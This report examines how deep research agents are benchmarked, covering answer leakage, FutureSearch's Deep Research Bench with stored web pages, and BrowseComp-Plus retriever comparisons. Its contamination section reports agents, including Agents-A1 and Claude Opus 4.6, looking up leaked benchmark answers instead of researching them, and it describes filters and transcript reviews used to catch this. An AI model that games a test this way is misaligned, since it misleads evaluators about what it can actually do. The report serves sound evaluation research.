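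Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing the agent's tentative answers to the same question just before and just after each leak. On MedMCQA, the share of correct answers rose from 19% to 79% after the agent read a page with the answer, but only from 14% to 26% after it read a page with the question alone. The share fell from 28% to 17% after search results with a suspicious address. The size of these changes is unreliable because a turn with no tentative answer counts as wrong, but question difficulty can't explain them. Having another turn doesn't explain the jump after a leaked answer either, since accuracy would then have risen in all three cases. The agent sometimes needed a further turn to benefit fully, because websites list the answer options in a different order and it first picked the wrong letter.

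This shows that the agent uses leaked answers, but not how many of those questions it would eventually have solved without them. To find out, researchers have to block the leaked pages and rerun the questions, as Han and colleagues did.

### Exposure in commercial products

Commercial products show less of their work, so Wang and colleagues matched questions against the pages each product visited and checked the matches by hand. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions. The rate was 9% for Step Deep Research, a Chinese product, and zero for Valyu, which searches curated sources such as the medical literature database PubMed.

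Gemini's 60% leakage rate measures its exposure to leaked pages, but it is weak evidence of how much they inflated its score. Gemini scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so leaked pages could have helped on very few questions. A high leakage rate on an easy benchmark can inflate scores less than a low rate on a hard one.

Valyu's clean result also depended on the choice of test. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from the abstracts of PubMed articles, Wang and colleagues found leakage on most of a 100-question sample, although they give the rate as 65% in one place and 78% in another. It is debatable whether this is contamination. Someone who wants to know whether a treatment works should look for the study that tested it, as Valyu did. Finding a page that states the conclusion is a success if PubMedQA is meant to test research, but it spoils the test if the aim is to measure reasoning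 from evidence. The issue is sharper in BrowseComp, where the agent is supposed to find a page that confirms all the clues, but not a copy of the benchmark's answer list.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to block sites that host benchmarks. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) tested five open agents on BrowseComp with and without filters on search queries, results and page addresses. The filters lowered total scores by 0.1 to 5.1 points. Agents-A1 fell furthest, from 63.4% to 58.3%. It had tried to reach benchmark material on 11.2% of questions, and its accuracy on those fell from 91.6% to 46.5%.

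The filters did not change the order of the five agents, but they moved Agents-A1 from above to below Glasseeker-9B, which scored 61.6%. Pang and colleagues built Glasseeker-9B, so they have an interest in the result. Still, a five-point fall is larger than many of the gaps between systems on leaderboards. Some of the fall may be a side effect of the filters, which block GitHub repositories and other pages that can hold legitimate evidence.

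No list of blocked sites is complete, and dataset owners' own protections have similar gaps. HLE and GPQA both require users to request access on Hugging Face, but Han and colleagues found that people with access had uploaded open copies. Some had also removed the canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find a benchmark in their training data and delete it. Blocking sites also doesn't prevent a model from answering with what it learned in training. Pang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp questions without searching.

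Evaluators can instead check the transcripts afterwards and correct the score. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, after an improved detection system showed that the model had sometimes obtained benchmark answers instead of researching them. Marking three of the single agent's answers wrong lowered its BrowseComp score from 83.97% to 83.73%. When the team of agents reran 11 flagged questions with the leaked sources blocked, it again answered eight correctly, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

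Marking suspect answers wrong is a harsher correction than rerunning the questions. If the single agent had done as well on a rerun as the team did, about two of its three suspect answers would still have counted as correct. But rerunning can also lower a score too much. Anthropic reran only questions the team had got right, so the score could not rise, and an agent can miss a question on a second attempt through ordinary variation between runs. Rerunning each question several times would reduce this problem but cost more. Anthropic also rechecked only the best single-agent setup, so its published scores for lower token limits may still include suspect answers.

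Checking transcripts takes a lot of work. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found it infeasible to read every transcript by hand, so it used language models as reviewers. For HLE, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review every transcript, and staff read the ones it flagged. In Wang and colleagues' study, the LLM judge accounted for $221 of the $858 total cost. Outsiders often can't check a closed product this way, because they see only its final answer and a list of sources.

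A private test set keeps the questions off the web, but Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that this closes only one of five routes to an inflated score, training on the questions themselves. A model may also have trained on the documents behind the questions, on reports of events it must predict, or on many questions of the same kind. And an agent can still find the answers during a test if a copy leaks. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes. Publishing transcripts lets others look for contamination but puts the questions online.

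Angulo and colleagues argue that whoever publishes a score should report that run's controls against answers found during the test, because an agent's searches differ from run to run and a benchmark's creators can't vouch for the controls in advance. In an audit of system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations, only one of the 21 documents to which the question applied fully described these controls. Disclosure is clearly rare, though the count is approximate because the two coders often disagreed about this item.

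Wang and colleagues recommend having every agent search an isolated collection of documents. The collection's builders can keep out all copies of the test if they check for them, and every agent gets the same evidence. FutureSearch's Deep Research Bench uses stored web pages partly for this reason. However, someone must build a collection large enough to contain the evidence for every question, and products that work only with their own search engines can't take part.

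## FutureSearch's Deep Research Bench: the same models in products and in one plain agent

FutureSearch, a company that sells research and forecasting agents, tested both language models and finished products in the spring of 2025. It ran 12 models in the same plain agent, on both the live web and stored pages. It also gave most of the same tasks to 11 commercial products, which could use only the live web. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) reports both sets of results. Because some models took part in both tests, the results show how much a model's standing depends on the agent or product it runs in.

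### Eight kinds of task

FutureSearch's Deep Research Bench began with 89 tasks in eight categories, and skilled researchers worked out the answers.

| Category | Example | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Find Number | The highest reported score on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark | 1 or 0 |
| Derive Number | Months between the release of Google's PaLM 540B and the first open-weight model to beat it on a standard test | 1 or 0 |
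| Find Original Source | Where a news story's claim about AI-written propaganda comes from | 1 or 0 |
| Find Dataset | Data on the number of big AI labs in China | Share of required datasets found |
| Gather Evidence | The effect of language models on the environment | Share of required items found |
| Populate Reference Class | All major AI data centers in the US | Items found, usually with a penalty for wrong ones |
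| Compile Dataset | US software developer jobs, 2019 to 2023 | As above, by row |
| Validate Claim | Whether Tesla announced a hydrogen car called Model H | Closeness to a human estimate |

In the Cybench task, the agent has to return the number, its source and an extract that contains it. It scores 1 if the number is right, the extract supports it, and the source is at least as reliable as the one the researchers used, and 0 otherwise. On a similar task, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped too early. It ran a few searches, found a leaderboard and reported the top figure, which was wrong.

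The scoring penalizes a confident wrong number no more than an admission of failure, though the difference matters to anyone who plans to rely on the answers. In a guide to the results, FutureSearch (2025) estimated from reading the agents' runs that 70 to 80% of failures in this category were wrong answers, not refusals.

Validate Claim works differently. If the agent gives a claim probability a and the human researchers gave it h, the score is

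1 − |a − h| / max(h, 1 − h).

Suppose the researchers put the chance of the Tesla claim being true at 5% and an agent says 30%. The agent scores 1 − 0.25/0.95 = 0.74, which is high for an estimate six times the researchers' figure. An agent that said 50% every time would never score below 0.5. This high minimum may partly explain why models with no tools averaged almost as much in this category (0.61) as the same agent design with live search (0.62). Search made more difference in the other seven categories.

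Bosse and colleagues guess that a perfect agent would score about 0.8 overall, because some reference answers are debatable and the LLM judges make mistakes. They think a capable researcher with plenty of time would reach that level.

### How RetroSearch replaces the live web

RetroSearch is FutureSearch's system for giving agents stored web pages instead of live ones. Once someone writes a task, the software searches for relevant pages, downloads them and stores their text, often tens of thousands of pages for one task. For a task about the most notable cybersecurity incidents of the past decade, it first searches for background, then uses what it finds to generate narrower searches on topics such as ransomware attacks or annual security reports, which lead to further searches. Bosse and colleagues did not use an agent to collect the pages because that could favor agents that search in a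 similar way.

When an agent sends a query during the test, RetroSearch does the following:

1. It runs the query on Google as it stands that day, through a paid service called Serper.
2. It looks for a stored copy of each result, first in its own database and then in archives such as Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages.
3. It removes any result that has no stored copy.
4. It has a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write a new extract for each remaining page from the first 5,000 or so characters.
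5. It returns the list in Google's usual format.

If the agent then opens a result, it gets the stored page.

So the pages are fixed, but the ranking isn't. Google still decides which stored pages an agent sees and in what order, and Shao and colleagues' repeated searches showed how much its top ten can change in a week. There is also a slower problem. As Google returns more pages written after the snapshot, RetroSearch has to remove more of them, so an agent tested a year later could see shorter lists than its predecessors did. Bosse and colleagues expected the ranking to have little effect, and planned to make new snapshots from time to time because newer models will have learned about later events in training. (BrowseComp-Plus, in the next section, searches a fixed collection directly and so avoids the ranking problem.)

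Stored pages can make a task harder or easier than it would be on the live web. If the crawl missed a key page, every agent fails. If it missed misleading pages, the task becomes too easy. Bosse and colleagues consider the second problem harder to prevent, because nobody can predict every way an agent could go wrong.

RetroSearch also lets FutureSearch hide pages. About a quarter of the tasks ask an agent to reproduce published work, so FutureSearch has to block the agent's access to it.

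### The plain agent on live and stored pages

The plain agent used the ReAct loop with two tools, a Google search and a page reader. It could take at most 50 actions per task, though a typical run took 5 to 15 rounds. The prompts were short and did not ask for thoroughness, because Bosse and colleagues wanted them to resemble what people type into a chat window. Each model attempted each task twice.

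Even this harness differed slightly between models. Reasoning models often refused to write out a "thought", apparently because their developers had trained them not to reveal internal reasoning, so the agent skipped that step for them. For models that accepted both versions, Bosse and colleagues found that skipping the step did not hurt performance.

The table gives average scores for the 11 entries with results on both kinds of page. Two models appear twice, once with thinking on and once with it off.

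| Model | Live web | Stored pages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.51 | 0.46 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.48 | 0.39 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.46 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.41 | 0.34 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Mistral Small | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.03 |
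| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.27 | 0.23 | −0.04 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.20 | 0.24 | +0.04 |

Nine of the 11 models scored lower on stored pages than on the live web, and the average fall across all 11 was about 0.03, most likely because some pages were missing. The two rankings are still close, with a rank correlation of about 0.92 (1 would be an identical order). Stored pages are therefore good enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but less reliable for ranking models with similar scores. For example, o3 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.06 on the live web and tied with it on stored pages. With 89 tasks, the standard error of a score can be as high as 0.05, so a gap of that size is weak evidence that one model is better, whether the pages are live or stored.

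Bosse and colleagues also had o3 check sampled runs from six entries for errors. GPT-4 Turbo, the oldest of the six, forgot information it had already found in 36% of its steps, compared with 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. Both models invented details at about the same low rate. Forgetting was the best predictor of a low score, but the three kinds of error the check could reliably detect explained only about a tenth of the variation in scores.

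### Eleven products on the live web

FutureSearch's staff typed each task once into each product's own interface. When OpenAI's Deep Research asked a clarifying question, they replied "You decide." When Gemini Deep Research proposed a plan, they accepted it. They then asked each product to put its answer into a fixed format for scoring. They couldn't block pages inside someone else's product, so they left out the tasks that depend on blocking, which left 66.

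In its guide, FutureSearch sorts the products into rough groups:

| Result | Products |
|---|---|
| Clearly best | ChatGPT with o3 and web search |
| Decent | OpenAI Deep Research; Gemini Deep Research |
| Middling | Grok DeepSearch; Perplexity Pro; Gemini 2.5 Pro with search; Claude Research; Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search |
| Poor | Perplexity Deep Research; ChatGPT with GPT-4.5 and search; DeepSeek with search |

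ChatGPT with o3 also beat every model in the plain agent, including o3. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet did noticeably better in FutureSearch's plain agent than in either of Anthropic's products.

### Why o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved in opposite directions

Anthropic's products could not read PDFs at the time, as far as FutureSearch could tell, while the plain agent could. Several tasks had answers or useful evidence in PDFs. The products' inability to read them probably accounts for part of Claude's deficit, though FutureSearch did not rerun the tasks without PDFs to find out how much.

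The reason for o3's gain is less certain. FutureSearch noticed that o3 in ChatGPT often rechecked its findings before answering. Bosse and colleagues suggest that hidden instructions in ChatGPT encouraged this, or that OpenAI had trained o3 to work with its internal search tool. The first explanation fits o3's behavior in the plain agent, where it was one of the two models most likely to stop at the first plausible answer and once returned a guess without doing any research. A short prompt would hurt such a model more than others, and a few sentences asking for thoroughness might have closed much of the gap, though nobody tested that either.

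In the plain agent, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored almost the same on the live web (0.51 and 0.49), but the scores of the products built on them were far apart. Neither set of results predicts the other, as with the invented models A and B in the first section.

Even running both models in the same plain agent doesn't show which is stronger. ChatGPT's result shows that o3 could do better than it did in the plain agent, and the test included no comparably good harness for Claude. FutureSearch also limited Claude's thinking to 2,048 tokens per step, while o3 ran at its default effort. A higher limit might have helped Claude, or it might have made no difference, since Claude scored nearly as well on the live web with thinking switched off.

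### Chat with search against deep research modes

Four of the companies offered both an ordinary chat with web search and a dedicated research mode. At OpenAI and Perplexity, the ordinary chat did clearly better. At Google, Gemini Deep Research was well ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with search. Claude Research scored slightly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search, but FutureSearch considers that difference noise.

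Chat won two of the four comparisons, deep research won one, and one was nearly tied, which is weak evidence for a general rule. FutureSearch still recommended ordinary chat as the default, partly because it was faster, its answers were easier to read, and users could follow up more easily.

OpenAI's case is the most informative because o3 powered both products. Bosse and colleagues conclude that the extra training behind Deep Research brought limited gains on questions with simple, clear criteria. They add that people who prefer it may want a long introduction to an unfamiliar subject, which this benchmark doesn't reward. The scoring may also have put the research modes at a disadvantage, because their long reports had to be converted into short structured answers and some material was lost. In one instance, a product found 19 web addresses but listed only 17 in the final format. Gemini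 Deep Research never produced the required format, so staff exported its reports, had another model convert them, and corrected the errors they noticed.

### How far to trust the product results

Sixty-six tasks are too few to reliably separate products with similar scores. If one product scored 1 and the other 0 on a quarter of the tasks, the standard error of the difference between their average scores would be about 0.06, and a product would need a lead of roughly 0.12 for us to be fairly sure it was better. Each task was also run only once, which makes the comparison less reliable because deep research agents often change their answers when run again. The results for individual categories are even less reliable, with about eight tasks in each. Bosse and colleagues report that nearly every product did consistently badly on at least one kind of question, but with samples that small, some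 would do so by chance.

They wrote that they were not confident the o3 contrast would hold in a larger sample. But the guide, published a month later, credits OpenAI with an exceptionally good job on the software around o3 and suggests that Anthropic had put little effort into its own. The evidence had not changed, so the more cautious reading is better. The Claude contrast is easier to believe because a missing PDF reader is a plausible cause that anyone could have checked at the time.

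The two tests also use different task sets and web pages. The plain agent's 0.51 for o3 covers all 89 tasks, so it shouldn't be compared with ChatGPT's score on 66. Bosse and colleagues' claim that ChatGPT did better comes from a separate comparison on the 66 shared tasks. Comparing a product with a stored-page score would add another error, since moving from live to stored pages lowered o3's score by 0.05. The product results can't be repeated because the companies have since changed or replaced their products, a problem discussed in the section on ReportBench.

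FutureSearch has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *How Much Does Deep Research Cost?* charts benchmark scores against cost and highlights the models that power its own service. The 2025 advice, however, went against that interest. FutureSearch told ordinary users to choose ChatGPT with o3 and said it saw no strong argument for most of them to build their own agents.

### The leaderboard in 2026

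FutureSearch continued testing models in the plain agent but stopped testing products. By December 2026 it had expanded the benchmark to 169 tasks, all on stored pages. On the leaderboard, last updated in June, Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort was first with 0.553, at $0.53 per task. Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5 were within 0.013 of it. The leaderboard did not include Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

The old model o3 scored 0.452 on the current leaderboard and 0.46 on stored pages in 2025, but these scores come from different tests. By June 2025, FutureSearch had changed some tasks and the agent's design, and it warned readers not to compare new scores with the paper's. It has added many tasks since. Comparing Opus 4.6's 0.553 with o3's original 0.51 would therefore suggest hardly any progress in a year, while the gap is 0.10 on the current leaderboard, where both models faced the same tasks. Recent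 scores have also changed. FutureSearch reported 53.1% for Opus 4.6 at low effort in its article on costs, but 51.4% on the June leaderboard.

Newer models don't always score higher in the plain agent. Opus 4.8 at high effort got 0.502, well below Opus 4.6. At low effort, GPT-5.4 got 0.351, the lowest score on the list, while GPT-5 got 0.496. GPT-5.4 also ran for an estimated 139 seconds, compared with 230 for GPT-5, so it may have done less research before answering. These low scores may reflect how a model behaves in this harness at this setting more than what it could do in a product.

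Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, republishes the results on its benchmark site. Its *DeepResearchBench* page describes the ReAct agent, the stored pages and the limit of 50 actions per attempt. The page labels the benchmark "externally evaluated" and takes its data from FutureSearch's leaderboard, so a score that appears in both places comes from the same test. Epoch AI's spelling of the name is easy to confuse with DeepResearch Bench, the report-writing benchmark by Du and colleagues.

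An outside comparison suggests that the plain-agent scores are a poor guide to which products people like. *DR-Arena* (2026) compared several benchmarks with Search Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers from AI systems with search. Across six systems, FutureSearch's scores had a rank correlation of −0.90 with the votes, so the systems that people preferred tended to score worse. But five of the six had Search Arena ratings within 17 points of one another, a gap at which the higher-rated system would win only about 52% of votes, so their order could easily have been different. *DR-Arena* also promotes a rival benchmark, which did best in the comparison. Voters judge finished systems, including how their answers read, while FutureSearch's plain agent leaves out each company's own search and instructions.

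Outside researchers who want to rerun the test on the same pages need FutureSearch's help. For a related forecasting benchmark that also uses RetroSearch, FutureSearch asks researchers to email for access to the system. The company's evaluation page now lists forecasting first, ahead of Deep Research Bench, and its newest forecasting leaderboard does include Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

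## BrowseComp-Plus: one fixed document collection for every model and search engine

BrowseComp-Plus uses 830 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions and replaces the live web with a stored collection of 100,195 documents. Chen and colleagues released it in August 2025 so that researchers could change either the model or the search engine while keeping the other the same. FutureSearch's agents also read stored pages, but Google's search results still determined which pages they saw. In BrowseComp-Plus, researchers run the retriever themselves over the same documents every time, so its rankings stay the same too.

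### From 1,266 questions to 830

BrowseComp consists of questions and answers, without the web pages that support them. To find those pages, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked for a table of clues, web addresses and supporting text. The model failed to produce this table for 124 questions. For another 137, the team could not download every page o3 listed, partly because o3 had made up some of the addresses. That left 1,005 questions.

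Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages. They marked the passage that supported each clue and decided whether the documents together answered the whole question. If something was missing, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. The team kept 830 questions and removed the rest, including 42 that needed distances from Google Maps and 13 with ambiguous answers.

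One of the surviving questions asks for the title of a publication about cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication has three authors, one of whom was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another of whom has a PhD. The answer is "The Fundamentals of Bread Making: The Science of Bread". The evidence documents for this question are the publication's page and the staff pages of those two authors. Only the publication's page gives the title, so it is a gold document, meaning one that contains the final answer.

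Chen and colleagues also added misleading documents to the collection. They had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, then sent each query to Google and downloaded up to 100 results for it. The average question has 6.1 evidence documents, 2.9 gold documents and 76 misleading ones.

### Keyword search, embeddings and recall

BM25, a standard method of keyword search from the 1990s, scores a document by the query words it contains. For each query word t, it adds

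idf(t) · f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁(1 − b + bL)),

where f is the number of times the word appears in the document and L is the document's length divided by the average length. The factor idf(t) is larger for rarer words. The setting k₁ controls how much repeated uses of a word add to the score, and b controls how much long documents lose.

BM25 gives a page about bread no credit for the query word "culinary" unless the page contains that word. An embedding retriever can connect the two because it uses a neural network to turn the query and each document into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It returns the documents whose lists are closest to the query's. The strongest embedding retriever in the original experiment was Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

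Recall is the share of a question's evidence documents that a search finds. A search that returns the bread publication and one of the two staff pages has a recall of 2/3. When Chen and colleagues used each full question as the query, the top five results from BM25 had an average recall of 1.2%, and those from Qwen3-Embedding-8B had 14.5%. Agents do much better because they write their own queries and search many times. GPT-5 found 61.7% of the evidence even with BM25, using about 23 searches per question.

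Every model in the main experiment had the same search tool, which returned the first 512 tokens of five documents per query. For 86.5% of the questions, at least one gold document contains the answer within those 512 tokens.

### What changing the retriever does

The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly, as judged by GPT-4.1. All of these models are now old. The scores without search come from the July 2026 version of Chen and colleagues' paper, and the others date from August 2025.

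| Model | No search | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 3.1% | 28.7% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 15.5% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7% | 14.3% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0% | 3.5% | 10.4% |

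GPT-5 gained 14 points when it used the better retriever with the same instructions, tool and documents. It also made fewer searches, 21.7 per question instead of 23.2. On the live web, it would be easy to attribute a gain like this to a better model.

How much a better retriever helps depends on the model. Sonnet 4 gained 22 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro fewer than 10, so adjusting one company's score by a fixed number of points for a better retriever would not make it comparable with another's.

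### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4 change places

With BM25, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than Opus 4 (19.04% to 15.54%), but with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, Opus 4 scored higher (36.14% to 28.67%). The invented models A and B in the first section also switched places, but here only the retriever changed.

Opus 4's lead is 62 questions (300 to 238), which is significant by McNemar's test however much the two models' correct answers overlapped. Gemini's lead is 29 questions (158 to 129), which is significant only if there were fewer than about 204 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the models' successes were unrelated, there would be about 238 such questions. The true number is probably lower because models tend to succeed on the same easy questions, but Gemini's lead is still less certain than Opus 4's. The 11-point swing in the lead between the two retrievers is too large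 to be chance.

Both models found about 23% of the evidence with BM25, but Gemini's accuracy without any search was 5 points higher, which is enough to account for its lead with BM25. With the better retriever, Opus 4 found 51% of the evidence and Gemini 35%, perhaps because Opus 4 searched ten times per question and Gemini six. Prior knowledge may therefore matter more when the retriever is poor, and repeated searching more when it is good. Nobody has tested this explanation, for example by making both models search equally often.

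A third retriever might favour Gemini again, so a company choosing a model should test it with the search engine it plans to use.

### From no search to all the evidence

Chen and colleagues also varied other parts of the setup. GPT-4.1's results show how much each change matters:

| What GPT-4.1 had | Correct |
|---|---|
| No search | 3.9% |
| BM25 | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a whole-document reader | 43.6% |
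| Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a reranker | 47.1% |
| All the evidence documents, without searching | 93.5% |

The last row shows how well the models answered when they were given the documents and didn't have to search. GPT-4.1 got only 6.5% of the questions wrong, so most of its failures when searching came from not finding the right documents. The annotators checked that 6.5% and confirmed that the documents contained the answers. Qwen3-32B scored 83.3% in the same test. It trailed GPT-4.1 by 10 points there and by 25 when both had to search with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, so its main weakness was searching.

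Chen and colleagues overstate their result when they treat 93.5% as the score GPT-4.1 could reach with a perfect retriever. The test also removes the misleading documents, the 512-token limit and the need to think of good queries, whereas even a perfect retriever can only respond to the queries the agent sends.

Models scored higher when they could use the whole-document reader to read past the 512-token limit. GPT-4.1 used it about twice per question and gained 8 points, while Qwen3-32B used it about once every four questions and gained 1.3 points. The effect of removing the limit therefore depends partly on how often a model uses the reader.

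A reranker is a second model that reorders the retriever's results. In this test it reordered the top 20 documents, and GPT-4.1's score rose by almost 12 points. The right documents were often among those 20 but ranked too low for the agent to see.

The effort tests used OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, which have low, medium and high reasoning settings. Searching with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the 20-billion-parameter model scored 13.4%, 29.9% and 34.6% at the three settings. Its score at high effort beat the 120-billion-parameter model's 24.9% at low effort. The smaller model's gains can't be attributed to reasoning alone, because its searches also rose from 2 to 24 per question.

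Because the evidence documents are labelled, researchers can also measure how well a model cites them. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B as the search engine, gpt-oss-120B answered more questions correctly than Opus 4, but it cited only 56% of the evidence documents it had retrieved, compared with 72% for Opus 4. A user who wants to check the sources might therefore prefer Opus 4, even though it was less accurate.

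### The leaderboard in 2026

LightOn's *The Bloated Retriever Era Is Over* (2026) lists the top five entries on the public leaderboard as of March 19. LightOn, a French AI company, submitted two of them. "Standard" means the original search tool, and "custom" means the submitter changed it.

| Model | Retriever | Harness | Correct | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Reason-ModernColBERT (LightOn) | Custom | 87.6% | 13.3 |
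| GPT-5-mini | openJiuwen-deepsearch | Custom | 80.0% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5 | Reason-ModernColBERT (LightOn) | Standard | 79.5% | 19.3 |
| GPT-5 | Mixedbread Search | Custom | 78.4% | 44.7 |
| GPT-5 | Mixedbread Search | Standard | 74.1% | 21.2 |

All five entries use GPT-5 or its smaller version, so these results are much more useful for comparing retrievers than for comparing models. With the standard tool, GPT-5 scores 57.6% using BM25, 71.7% using Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 74.1% using Mixedbread's search and 79.5% using LightOn's retriever. LightOn's retriever has only 149 million parameters. It keeps a separate list of numbers for each token instead of one for the whole document, so it can match details that a single list would obscure.

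LightOn's custom harness, which adds only a function for reading whole documents, raised GPT-5's score by another 8 points. LightOn says its retriever is the first to lead on accuracy, recall, calibration and search calls at once. But its highest recall came from the standard run and its highest accuracy from the custom run, and openJiuwen's system used fewer than half as many searches.

GPT-5's scores with BM25 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B are slightly higher here than in the original experiment because the judge changed from GPT-4.1 to Qwen3-32B. Tevatron now prefers Qwen3-32B for its *BrowseComp-Plus Leaderboard* because anyone can keep a copy of it, while GPT-4.1 may not remain available. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) regraded the published answers with GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5's answers with Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 70.1% with GPT-4.1 as the judge, 71.7%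 with Qwen3-32B and 73.0% with GPT-5.3-Codex. Because the answers were identical, a gap of two or three points between scores from different judges means very little.

Naming the model and the retriever doesn't fully describe a setup either. In Tevatron's data file, gpt-oss-120B at high effort with Qwen3-Embedding-8B is listed at 44.1% in August 2025 and 57.0% in December. Searches rose from 18 to 42 per question, so something else in the setup had changed. Harnesses can make a large difference on this collection, as described in the next section, on *CORE* (2026).

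### A better-tuned keyword search

The August 2025 results seem to show that keyword search is not good enough for deep research, but Hsu and colleagues suspected that Chen and colleagues had set up BM25 badly. The usual default settings, k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4, suit short passages, while the collection's documents average more than 5,000 words.

With the default settings, a word that appears ten times in a document of average length counts only 1.7 times as much as a word that appears once. So a long page that mentions every query word in passing can outrank a page about the subject. Hsu and colleagues used k₁ = 25 and b = 1, which raises the ratio to 7.4 and penalises long documents more heavily. In a test with GPT-5.4 on 100 questions, this change alone raised accuracy from 64% to 82%.

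In Pi-Serini, a new harness, each search retrieves up to 1,000 documents. The agent sees the first five, can browse further down the list, and can open any document. GPT-5 scored 74.6% with BM25 in this harness. Under the same judge, its original BM25 run scored 58.3% and its run with Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 73.0%.

Much of the original 14-point gap therefore probably came from BM25's settings and from a tool that showed only five short extracts. This does not show that BM25 is as good as embeddings, because Hsu and colleagues did not test Qwen3-Embedding-8B in Pi-Serini, where browsing and full documents might have helped it too. They also chose BM25's settings using 100 of the benchmark's own questions.

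The small collection also helps. GPT-5 made about 11 searches per question in Pi-Serini, each returning up to 1,000 documents. Together, those searches could return about 11,000 documents, or as much as 11% of the collection, which makes it less impressive that they included 90.5% of the evidence. The same number of pages would be a negligible share of the web. Even with this small collection, the agent saw extracts from only 63% of the evidence documents.

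Pi-Serini also gives a more recent comparison of models, all with the same tools and a limit of 300 seconds per question. GPT-5.5 scored 83.1% ($292 for a full run), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 69.8% ($247) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 68.1% ($29). Opus 4.7 made 9 tool calls per question and GPT-5.5 made 19. Hsu and colleagues observed that Opus 4.7 often kept searching around a weak guess, while GPT-5.5 went back to the original clues. These scores are specific to this harness, and instructing Opus 4.7 to reconsider its guesses might narrow the gap.

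### Are the questions and documents too convenient?

BrowseComp-Plus leaves out about a third of BrowseComp's questions. A question was kept only if o3 could find supporting pages when given the answer, the team could download those pages, and the students could verify them. Questions that depend on obscure or interactive pages were more likely to be dropped, so scores on the two benchmarks should not be compared directly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that using o3 may have favoured pages that this OpenAI model finds easily, although the students replaced many of them.

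The larger problem is that the team built the collection around the questions. It is certain to contain the evidence, and most of its other documents came from searches about one of the questions, so an agent never has to find a page among billions of unrelated ones. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google's live search, 10 points lower than with Qwen3-Embedding-8B on the stored collection. Both the documents and the retriever differed, so the gap doesn't show how much easier the collection itself makes the task.

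Chen and colleagues tried to address the size problem by adding web pages from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection. The August 2025 paper describes the resulting set of 9,771,311 documents as "roughly 10 times larger" than the original. It is nearly 100 times as large, and the 2026 version omits the phrase.

| Model and retriever | Original collection | Enlarged collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, BM25 | 3.5% | 5.4% |
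| Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| Search-R1-32B, BM25 | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Search-R1-32B, Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 10.4% | 8.3% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the larger collection does not change the ranking of retrievers or agents. The embedding retriever stays ahead, but its lead with Qwen3-32B falls from 6.9 points to 1.7, which could be chance. The check is even weaker evidence about the ranking of models. With the embedding retriever, the two models tied on the original collection, and with BM25 they swapped places by a few questions. Both search fewer than two times per question. The test would have been much more informative with GPT-5 or o3, which search more than twenty times and can recover from a bad result.

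Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, moved some of the BrowseComp-Plus questions to ClimbMix, a set of 553 million documents for training language models. It is about 5,500 times as large as the BrowseComp-Plus collection. Only 80 questions passed the checks, and the team had to revise 43 of those. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, using BM25, answered 85.0% correctly, and Google's open model Gemma 4 31B answered 27.5% correctly. Strong agents can evidently search a far larger collection, but 80 questions are too few to separate models with similar scores.

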